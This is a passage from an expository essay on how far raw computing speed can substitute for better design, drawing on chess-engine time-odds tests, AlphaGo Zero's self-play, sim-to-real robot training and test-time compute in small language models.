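Later tests found the same pattern in many programs. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021) gave one copy of a program twice as long per move as the other. Here are the gains for four of the eleven programs:

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws at 8 against 16 |
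|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |
| ProDeo 3.1 | 2800 | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 | 58% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

Sixteen times the thinking time adds about 470 rating points to Fruit and 110 to Stockfish 14. The gain from doubling the time is smaller for stronger programs and for programs that already have more time.

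Part of the decline comes from the way ratings work. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so two very good players draw most of their games even if one sees much further ahead. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, suggests how large this effect is. In games with about a minute for each player, Stockfish 17 was 72 points ahead of Stockfish 14 from balanced starting positions and 164 points ahead from positions that favoured one side, which make draws less common.

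Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top programs used to gain something like 70 points from a doubling and now gain almost none. That overstates the decline, at least for Stockfish 14. In those matches, it gained about 21 points per doubling in games from balanced positions and 39 in games from unbalanced ones when its time rose from one minute to eight and Stockfish 17's stayed at one. Blass may be nearly right about the newest programs in long, balanced games.

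Extra processors are not quite as good as extra speed. In an older test on the same page, Stockfish gained 218 points when one processor had eight times as long to think, and 179 points when eight processors had the normal time. Chess search divides well among processors, but serial depth limits the gain because some of the work has to wait for earlier results.

### New programs on old machines

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for measurements of how much chess progress came from better programs and how much from better computers. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring how much computing power a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware, and how much an old program needs to compete with a new one running on modern hardware.

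hippke had already tried something like the first test in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A hardware overhang is a situation in which computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using 30 processors and 480 chips made specially for chess. hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine, to imitate older machines, and estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994.

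The first estimate was too generous because it relied on general measures of processor speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), by hippke, replaced these with records of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on old computers. This moved the date to 1997, about nine years before ordinary home-computer programs reached the same level. Deep Blue's designers still could have done without a supercomputer if a program like Stockfish had existed.

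In the 2021 post, hippke also tested how Stockfish 8 weakens when it is slowed down. The program started with 17.5 million positions per move and a rating of 3302. After twelve halvings, it had about 4,300 positions per move and a rating of 1903. The first four halvings lowered the rating by 97 points in total, and the last four lowered it by 899. Single steps are noisy because some matches had only 100 games, but a ninefold difference is much too large to be noise. The shape of the curve depends on the program. Houdini 3 gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points at about one million.

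### Old programs on new machines

For the second test, hippke chose Rebel 6, a mid-1990s program from a series that had won a world computer championship in 1992. In the first overnight match, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. A score of zero gives no finite rating difference, so the match could not measure how much weaker Rebel was. hippke then rented a server and ran 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63.

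Rebel had a rating of 2415 in 1996 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. On the modern machine, it has an estimated rating of 2689, which is 941 points below Stockfish's 3630. On these figures, running Rebel about 200 times faster raised its rating by 274 points, or 36 per doubling of speed, and closed less than a quarter of the gap between its 1996 rating and Stockfish's.

The 941 figure was measured directly, but the 274 figure is less reliable because it comes from comparing a 1996 Swedish rating list with a modern list based on different games. ProDeo, a later program by Rebel's author, gained between 88 and 127 points per doubling in the time-odds matches. hippke wondered whether 274 was too low and attributed it to diminishing returns, but a mismatch between the two lists could explain much of the shortfall.

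In the reverse comparison, which doesn't use old ratings, Stockfish 13 played about as well as Rebel while examining 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million. The better design was therefore equivalent to an 800-fold increase in speed at Rebel's level of play.

Some of that advantage comes from choosing which positions to skip. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to complete a nominal 30-ply search from the starting position, while Stockfish 17 examined only 6.3 million. Skipping so many is risky in a shallow search. When ProDeo and Stockfish 8 searched to the same nominal depth in matches reported in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, ProDeo scored 92 per cent at four plies but only 30 per cent at twelve. Stockfish's design helps only when the program has enough speed to use it, so there is no single answer to whether speed or design matters more, even for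 one pair of programs.

### How much speed makes up for a better program

If a new program is $D$ points stronger than an old one, and each doubling of speed is worth $g$ points to the old one, the old program needs to run faster by a factor of

$$k = 2^{D/g}.$$

If, for illustration, the new program is 700 points stronger and each doubling of speed adds 50 points, the old program needs 14 doublings to match it, or about 16,000 times the speed. The next table repeats this calculation with measured figures.

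| Old and new program | Gap in points | Points per doubling | Speed-up from the formula | Speed-up in a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 379 | 63 | 65 times | 32 times |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, using Rebel's old rating | 941 | 36 | Over 70 million times | Not tested |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, using ProDeo's smallest gain | 941 | 88 | 1,700 times | Not tested |

For the two versions of Stockfish, the formula is off by a factor of two, which is reasonably good given the problems with rating scales. hippke found that version 3 equalled version 13 with 32 times the computing power, and that eight times the power closed 189 points of the gap. For Rebel, the formula's answer varies by a factor of more than 40,000 depending on the value assumed for a doubling of computing power.

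Even the larger Rebel figure may be too small, because the formula assumes that every doubling of speed adds the same number of points. If the gap is again an illustrative 700 points, the first doubling adds 50, and each later one adds 5 per cent less than the one before, the old program needs 24 doublings, or 17 million times the speed. If each adds 10 per cent less, the gains never total more than 500 points, so the old program never catches up.

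The Stockfish project's measurements show that an older version needs a larger speed advantage to match a newer one when both have more time. When Stockfish 17, from 2024, has ten seconds for the game, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about 6 times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long. The 16 is an extrapolation, because the published match results stop at 8 times, where Stockfish 14 is still behind.

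### Why enough speed would still reach perfect play

A curve that flattens like this looks as though it has a ceiling below the newer program. For chess, that can't be right in the long run, because a search of every line to the end would play perfectly, as Hutter noted. The rules are exact and they bring every game to an end, so every position has a fixed result under best play. Where a search gets that far, the program no longer needs its scoring rule, and Rebel's weaker judgement matters only where its search stops early. (Programs that discard some moves for good would first need that habit removed.)

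People have solved part of chess by computing the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. The databases that store these results take up 140 terabytes. Modern programs gain little from such databases. The six-piece databases added about 15 rating points to Stockfish 6 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15, which presumably finds most of the right moves without them.

So premise 2 of the dog argument, that a mind's design limits what it can work out however long it has, is false for a chess program of this kind. It can find a good move given enough time, and its design determines only how many steps that takes. But the number of steps can be enormous. Chess has roughly $10^{44}$ legal positions, and a good home computer in 2021 could examine 71 million a second. At that rate, visiting each position once would take more than $10^{28}$ years, and a computer a million times faster would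 still need more than $10^{22}$ years.

A dog has nothing like chess's legal moves, no complete list of steps that must eventually lead to a human insight, and no test like checkmate to tell it when it has reached one. Vinge may well be right about the dog, but if so, it's because dogs lack these things. Speed can sometimes improve the best answer a design reaches in practice.

### Go before 2016

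Go also has exact rules and fixed best play, so unlimited speed would solve it too. The players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. After one move each, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. Running a full search a thousand times faster adds 2.3 plies with 20 possible moves per turn, as at the start of a chess game, but only 1.2 with 361, as at the start of a Go game.

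Those extra plies also helped less, because Go programs had no good way to score the position at the end of them. Counting pieces gives a chess program a rough idea of who is winning. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves later. A program that looked slightly further ahead mostly reached more positions it couldn't evaluate. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go.

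The big advance in Go programs in 2006 was a new scoring method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many games from a position to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how many it wins. With this method, a program reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9-by-9 board. The method also made better use of speed, since a faster computer can play out more games before each move. But these programs still couldn't beat professionals on the full board without a handicap. AlphaGo, which had learned to judge positions through training, beat one in 2015 and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

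Thompson and colleagues found that across 104 Go programs since 1990, ten times the computing power went with 246 more rating points, almost the same as the 242 they found for 31 chess programs. This seems to contradict the idea that speed helped less in Go, but they compared different programs, and the newer ones usually had better methods as well as faster computers. Computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength among the chess programs but only 49 per cent among the Go programs, so Go programs with equally powerful computers could differ enormously in strength. A direct test would be to run a Go program from the 1990s on a modern machine, as hippke did with Rebel.

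## AlphaGo Zero: speed spent on practice

A traditional chess program uses its speed to choose the next move and keeps nothing from the search when the game ends. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, used most of its speed to practice and kept what it learned. Computers have been beating the best Go players for a decade, but AlphaGo Zero is still a good test of whether fast hardware can replace learning, or the years that learning takes, because it started with only the rules.

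### How the program taught itself

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by studying thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, as Google DeepMind (2017) put it, became its own teacher. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random.

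1. The network takes in a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, which is a first guess at what to play, and a value between −1 and 1, which predicts who will win.
2. A search improves on the guess. It follows 1,600 lines of play and uses the network to judge the new position at the end of each. It returns most often to moves that the network rated highly or that have turned out well so far. Each move's share of the visits gives a new and usually better set of probabilities.
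3. The program chooses a move from those shares, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network's probabilities come closer to the search's, and its values come closer to the actual results.
5. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over and plays the next 25,000 practice games.

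In step 4, training tries to make this number small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ is the network's predicted value and $z$ is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move $a$, the network's probability is $p_a$ and the search's is $\pi_a$. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win. The first term is then $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training raises the value the network gives to similar positions. If the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent and the search gives it 60 per cent, the second term pushes the network's probability up. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ from growing too large.

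The network is always trained to imitate a slightly stronger player, which is the same network with 1,600 steps of search added. After it learns from the search, the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves. The game results act as a verifier, without which the network and the search could keep misjudging a position in the same way.

### Eight years of thinking in three days

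In the first run, which lasted about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself at 0.4 seconds a move. Training used 64 graphics processors and 19 ordinary servers. The finished program played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. A person would have to play more than thirteen games a day to play that many in a thousand years, the time Vinge gave his dog.

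McAllester (2020), in the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, puts the thinking time in those games at about eight years, which fitted into three days because the equivalent of about a thousand games ran at once. Playing one game at a time, the program would have taken eight years to reach the same strength, allowing for some luck. This is a uniform speed-up, because the player, the opponent and the board all ran faster together. The fast hardware shortened the training time but did not reduce the amount of learning the program had to do.

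Playing more games at once can't shorten the training indefinitely. At 25,000 games a batch, 4.9 million games make 196 batches, and each batch needs a player that learned from earlier ones. A game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds. If every game lasted that long, playing the batches one after another would take over four hours, even with a separate machine for every game. Cutting that further would require faster chips, because this part of the work has serial depth.

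After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it showed the fundamentals of the game. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Ladders, long forced captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

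Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. In Go, then, a few days of fast practice produced a stronger player than training on a large collection of human games did.

The learner's design also mattered, because better designs learned more from the same games. When the researchers trained four networks on a single collection of practice games, a newer arrangement of layers than AlphaGo Lee's added over 600 rating points, and using one network for both moves and values added about 600 more.

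### The network without its search

For a second run, DeepMind doubled the number of blocks of layers in the network and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. It then rated several players on the Elo scale, allowing five seconds a move. It also rated the new network alone, which evaluated each position once and played the move it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
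| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, same method but started on human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Through practice, the network alone became nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used 176 graphics processors and a full search. The network evaluated the board only once per move, without searching ahead.

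Search added another 2,130 points. The program ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds during training, so at that rate it would run about 20,000 in five seconds. Going from one simulation to 20,000 takes a little over 14 doublings, so search added about 150 points per doubling on average, more than any chess program gained in the time-odds matches.

Thinking time accounts for only part of the 2,130 points, because the search relied on the trained network at every step. AlphaGo Zero had the same kind of search on its first day, when it played like a beginner, so thinking helped little until practice had taught the network to make good guesses.

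The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* rates Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. If the two scales are comparable, the network alone was about 650 points weaker than him and the whole program nearly 1,500 points stronger. This network needed both the practice and the thinking to be superhuman.

### Trading practice for thinking

DeepMind soon applied almost the same method to other games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its new program, AlphaZero, used 5,000 TPUs to play practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four. One of the 5,000 TPUs would have needed over two years to generate the practice games of those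 four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew the rest.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second in that match, and Stockfish examined 70 million. These counts overstate AlphaZero's efficiency, because its large network needed far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's scoring rule. But they show that practice had partly replaced the search speed older programs relied on. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so practice had made its thinking more productive.

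Jones (2021) measured how training trades off against search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained many AlphaZero-style players for different amounts of time and gave them different amounts of search. A player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

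Suppose a player trains for one hour, looks at 225 positions per move and takes a hundredth of a second over each. At Jones's rate, these three players are equally strong:

| Training | Positions per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 225 | 2.25 seconds |
| 10 hours | 15 | 0.15 seconds |
| 100 hours | 1 | 0.01 seconds |

The exchange stops at the last row, because a search must examine at least one position. Going from the first row to the second takes nine extra hours of training once and saves 2.1 seconds on every move, so after about 15,400 moves the training has saved more time than it took. Within limits, speed can also replace practice. A machine 15 times faster would let the one-hour player match the ten-hour player without taking any longer over its moves.

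The limits turned out to be fairly tight. The research group Epoch AI repeated and extended the experiment, and Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* reports that the rate depends on how good the players are. Among weak players, saving a factor of ten in training costs a factor of about 40 in thinking. Among strong ones, about 13 times the thinking replaces 40 times the training. Near perfect play the exchange disappears, because larger networks with more training couldn't get there without search. Epoch AI never found a trade that spanned much more than a factor of 40 on either side, so nobody should use Jones's rate to work out what a millionfold speed-up would be worth. (Language models allow a similar trade.)

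Each further improvement also takes more computation than the last. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises Jones's other main result, that a player's rating rises with the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Going from one hour of training to ten adds as many points as going from ten to a hundred, until the player is nearly perfect.

### What the speed needed

Faster hardware made AlphaGo Zero a better player because step 4 of the loop turned each game into a lasting change in the network. Without that step, random guesses would still have guided the program's search after all 29 million games. Playing faster helps a mind only if it can learn more from the extra games.

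A learning rule also has to keep working as practice continues. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) point out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training. They estimate that networks up to a hundred times larger could have reached higher ratings in the same training time, if the patterns they found in the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago also hold for Go and chess. This is the flattening curve of premise 2, with practice in place of thinking time. Dogs like Chaser have a learning rule too, but game-playing programs can't show where a dog's curve flattens.

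Still, AlphaGo Zero is evidence against the idea that a fast mind shut off from the world must stagnate. Vinge's dog, at a million times normal speed, at least gets 8.8 hours of new experience. AlphaGo Zero received no outside information during training, yet it went from random moves to beating a program that had beaten a champion. In principle, everything it learned already followed from the rules of Go. Its practice was a kind of thinking whose results it kept, so the usual distinction between experience and time spent thinking doesn't apply.

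It fails because the rules of Go simulate the game perfectly, so a player who gets good at simulated Go is good at Go. Silver and colleagues list "perfect knowledge of the game rules" first among the things they gave AlphaGo Zero, which used the rules to work out where each move led and who had won. A successor, MuZero (2019), planned its moves with a model of the game that it had learned, but it still practised in games that ran by the exact rules.

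### Robots that practise in simulation

Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a robot's body, or the kitchen it works in, will behave. Engineers write simulators that approximate friction, weight and the delay in a motor, and they let the robot's control program practise there because practice is much faster and nothing breaks. Roboticists call the mismatch between the simulator and the real world the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, still treats it as a very complex problem.

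Walking now transfers well from simulation to real robots. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) took a quarter of an hour to train humanoid robots to walk over rough ground, running thousands of simulated robots at once on one graphics card. They randomly varied the simulated robots' mass, friction and motor response and kept shoving them, so that the program would learn to cope with a range of bodies that might include the real one. They then ran the trained programs on two models of real humanoid robot. One robot completed a dance of more than two minutes after longer training on four processors. The paper gives no success rates for the real robots.

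Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut the training time for walking to 46 seconds on four processors, though so far they have tested the result only in simulation. The obstacle was again serial depth, because each round of training was a long chain of small operations that each had to finish before the next could start. A bigger processor hardly helped until they shortened the chain and ran its separate parts in parallel.

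They also found a case in which more practice made the robot worse. At first, every simulated robot practised with random noise added to its movements. After about 45 minutes, the robot sank into a crouch when it ran without noise, and it fell in up to 61 per cent of test episodes. It was no longer getting any practice at moving normally, and letting half the robots practise without noise fixed the problem.

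Handling objects is harder than walking, and the results from 2026 vary widely. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a retractor, the tool that holds tissue aside during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), an arm picks things up and puts them somewhere else. *Skill2Real* (2026) covers four tasks for a robot arm, and *Zero-HLM* (2026) covers a humanoid that must both walk and handle objects. The lowest success rates come from *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) and *AffordSim* (2026), which both tested robot arms. All of these robots practised their tasks only in simulation.

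| Work | Success on the real robot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *SimRetract* | 90% grasped the tool, 78% also kept the tissue in place | 94% grasped it in simulation |
| *MolmoB0T* | 79% | 39% for a rival trained on real data |
| *Skill2Real* | 79% | 28% without the simulated practice |
| *Zero-HLM*, changed settings | 69% | 23% after 100 real demonstrations |
| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer* | 35% | None with the same design |
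| *AffordSim*, best program | 25% | Placing up to 40%, hanging a mug 10% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods, and the two lowest figures come from only ten trials per task. But the *MolmoB0T* result is striking, because the rival program had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. The paper's program, MolmoBot, learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. A scripted planner produced the demonstrations and the network learned to imitate them, so MolmoBot didn't learn the movements by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero learned its moves.

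*Zero-HLM* reports that, in the basic setting, 100 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 100 real ones, with success in 43 per cent of trials. The large lead in changed settings came from using 800 simulated demonstrations, which covered more starting points and object positions than the 100 real ones. Fast simulation helped because it let the robot practise in more situations.

A good score in simulation can be badly misleading. *SimRetract* gives the robot a mask that picks out the surgical instrument in the camera image. Taking the mask away lowered the success rate from 94 to 88 per cent in simulation, but from 90 to 22 per cent on the real robot. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions a worse failure, in which robots in a simulator learn shortcuts through spaces they couldn't pass through in reality. Faster practice would only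 make such a robot better at using those shortcuts. AlphaGo Zero had no such flaws to exploit, because its simulator was the game itself.

Simulators are weakest where the physics is hardest to write down. *MolmoB0T* is limited to rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, and it expects soft materials and tasks with a lot of contact to be difficult. Even with doors, a program that opened 78 per cent in simulation succeeded in only two of nine real attempts, partly because of faulty hardware. *MolmoB0T* also suggests that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including its own failures and people's corrections.

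Seo and colleagues describe how engineers deal with this. They train a program, try it on the real robot, find something the simulator left out, correct the simulator and train again. The training now takes minutes, but the real robot still has to walk, and sometimes fall, at normal speed before anyone knows what to correct.

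## Small language models given more time to think

In language models, the programs behind chatbots, extra thinking can also make up for some training. Training sets a model's parameters, but the amount of computation the model then uses on each question, called test-time compute, can vary. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. An experimenter can give a weak model a hundred times its usual number of steps, without changing its parameters, and see whether it catches up with a stronger model.

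People say a model has "more time to think" when it runs on a faster chip, when it makes many separate attempts at a problem, or when it writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Only the faster chip is strictly a speed-up, and on its own it doesn't improve the answers.

### A small model on a very fast chip

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta released in 2024. That August, the chip company Cerebras began serving it at 1,800 tokens a second, and the 70-billion-parameter version at 450. Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, reported a reply at 1,833 tokens a second from the company's demo. The startup Taalas has since built Llama 3.1 8B permanently into a chip, and says the chip produces over 17,000 tokens a second for each user. According to CNX Software's 2026 article, the chip is about ten times as fast as Cerebras's and costs a twentieth as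 much to build. Its main drawback is that it can't run any other model, though users can fine-tune this one with small add-ons.

At that speed, the chip could write 100,000 words, the length of a novel, in about eight seconds. The novel would be no better than one the same model wrote overnight on a laptop, because the model's parameters determine how likely each possible next token is, regardless of how long the calculation takes. The chip's answers may even be slightly worse than the original model's. According to beAroundHere's *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*, the chip stores each parameter in only 3 or 6 bits, and rounding numbers that coarsely usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

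The speed does let the model do more before a deadline. The Taalas chip could write about 38 answers from the small model in the time Cerebras's 2024 service took to write one of the same length from the large model. Whether 38 weak answers are worth more than one strong answer depends on how often the weak model is right and whether anyone can tell which of its answers are right.

### Many attempts at one problem

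Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so asking the same question again gives a new attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
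| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $p$ at 1 per cent, a hundred attempts contain one success on average. Some sets of a hundred contain two or three and others contain none, so the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, not 100.

At a million times normal speed, Vinge's dog would live its thousand years in 8.8 hours. In that time, the Taalas chip could write about a million attempts of 500 tokens each for a single user. If the model solves a problem once in a million tries, that many attempts would give it a two-in-three chance of solving it at least once. If the model solves it only once in a trillion tries, all the attempts would almost certainly fail.

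The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to a model's average score on a whole test can be misleading. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts at half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average is 10 per cent, and the formula would then predict that 50 attempts per problem will solve nearly everything. The model will actually solve half the problems and then stop improving.

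A chance of exactly zero is rare, however. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce correct reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular solution of 100 tokens would turn up once in $10^{500}$ attempts. So saying that a mind could reach an insight given unlimited attempts means very little, since the same is true of a dog walking on a keyboard. It is more useful to ask whether the mind could reach the insight in a feasible number of attempts.

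### Telling which attempt is right

A 63 per cent chance that one of a hundred answers is right is of little use without a verifier, some way to tell which one it is. Programmers can run tests on each program, and mathematicians can run each proof through a proof checker. Most questions, such as whether a business plan is sound, have no such test.

One substitute is to take the answer that comes up most often. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, a vote over enough attempts will nearly always be right. If those figures are reversed, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong, until it nearly always is.

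Another substitute is a second model trained to judge answers. Suppose this judge accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at a problem with a 1 per cent success rate, it accepts the 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones. If the success rate is one in a million, it accepts about one right answer and 50,000 wrong ones out of a million attempts. Running the model faster produces more right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so a better judge would help more than a faster chip.

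### What written steps add

Longer chains of reasoning let a model do more computation in sequence, which repeated attempts don't. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32. A model that answers immediately can use only that many layers in sequence between reading the question and answering it, however wide the layers are.

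Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the cups are swapped in pairs, first 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, and so on. To find where the ball ends up, a person would follow it through the swaps one at a time. A transformer that answers immediately takes in the whole list of swaps at once, and a long enough list needs more layers than it has. Unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, no transformer of fixed size can answer this question immediately for lists of every length, whatever its parameters are.

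The model can solve the problem by writing down where the ball is after each swap. Each step then requires only the last position it wrote and the next swap in the list, so a few layers are enough, and a list of $n$ swaps takes $n$ written steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how much it writes before answering a question of length $n$.

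| Written steps | What a suitable transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Can't follow the ball through every list of swaps |
| About $\log n$ | Hardly more, and still can't tell whether a network of one-way streets leads from A to B |
| About $n$ | Can follow the ball, and do any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| About $n^2$ | Can tell whether the one-way streets lead from A to B |
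| Any fixed power of $n$ | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a number of steps that is a fixed power of $n$ |

For a question of 1,000 tokens, $\log n$ is only about ten steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. (The "can't" entries depend on standard conjectures.) Their main result compares a transformer with a Turing machine, the imaginary computer that Bostrom's poodles were supposed to act out:

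$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ (for "chain of thought") is the set that some transformer can solve by writing $t$ tokens. The left half means that some transformer can solve any problem in $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ by writing $t$ tokens. The right half means that a transformer that writes $t$ tokens can't solve anything that would take a Turing machine much more than $t^2 + n^2$ steps. The tilde means that this limit ignores logarithmic factors.

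In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of the left half, each token the transformer writes records one step of the Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then finds what is on that square by looking back for the last token that recorded something written there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps.

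For a transformer that has to answer immediately, premise 2 of the dog argument is close to a theorem. Its design puts some problems out of reach, even on a faster chip. A million parallel attempts don't help much either, because each has the same 32 layers. They would amount to guessing among the five cups, and checking a guess requires following the swaps. The limit moves a long way if the transformer can write out its steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a similar result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps replace the extra layers a model would otherwise need for inherently serial problems.

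But the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and training still has to find them. It also makes some idealised assumptions about how the network attends to earlier tokens, and it allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow slightly with the length of the text. Like the poodles, the transformer has a tape, which is its own writing, and its success depends on whether it has learned to write down useful steps.

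Extra hardware also can't shorten the time that serial steps take. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with 32 billion parameters solved competition mathematics problems either in one chain of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens or in many chains of a fixed length followed by a majority vote. Longer chains gained more accuracy per token, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the separate chains ran at the same time. A faster chip therefore helps most when a model writes long chains.

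### A small model against one fourteen times larger

An influential early paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested whether extra thinking could make up for a smaller model. It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, using 500 high-school competition problems. The large model gave one answer to each problem. The small one used extra computation either to revise its answer repeatedly or to write many attempts while a second model scored the individual steps.

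To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave both models the same total amount of arithmetic, including their training. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes about $6ND_{\text{train}}$ operations, and having it write $D_{\text{use}}$ tokens takes about $2ND_{\text{use}}$. A model $M$ times as large costs $M$ times as much in both respects. If the small model multiplies its writing by $m$ to use up the difference, then

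$$6ND_{\text{train}} + 2mND_{\text{use}} = M\left(6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{use}}\right),$$

$$m = M + 3(M-1)\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}.$$

With $M = 14$, the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered give the small model these allowances:

| Tokens written in use, per training token | Thinking allowed, compared with one ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
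| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The money saved by training a small model can pay for long thinking on each question if the model answers few questions, but not if it answers many. Jones's Hex-playing programs involved the same trade-off between training and thinking time.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by having the small model try each one 2,048 times. With extra time to think, the small model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium problems, or with light use. The larger model usually won when the problems were hard or use was heavy. On the hardest fifth, none of the search methods made much progress, as the formula for repeated attempts predicts when $p$ is close to zero.

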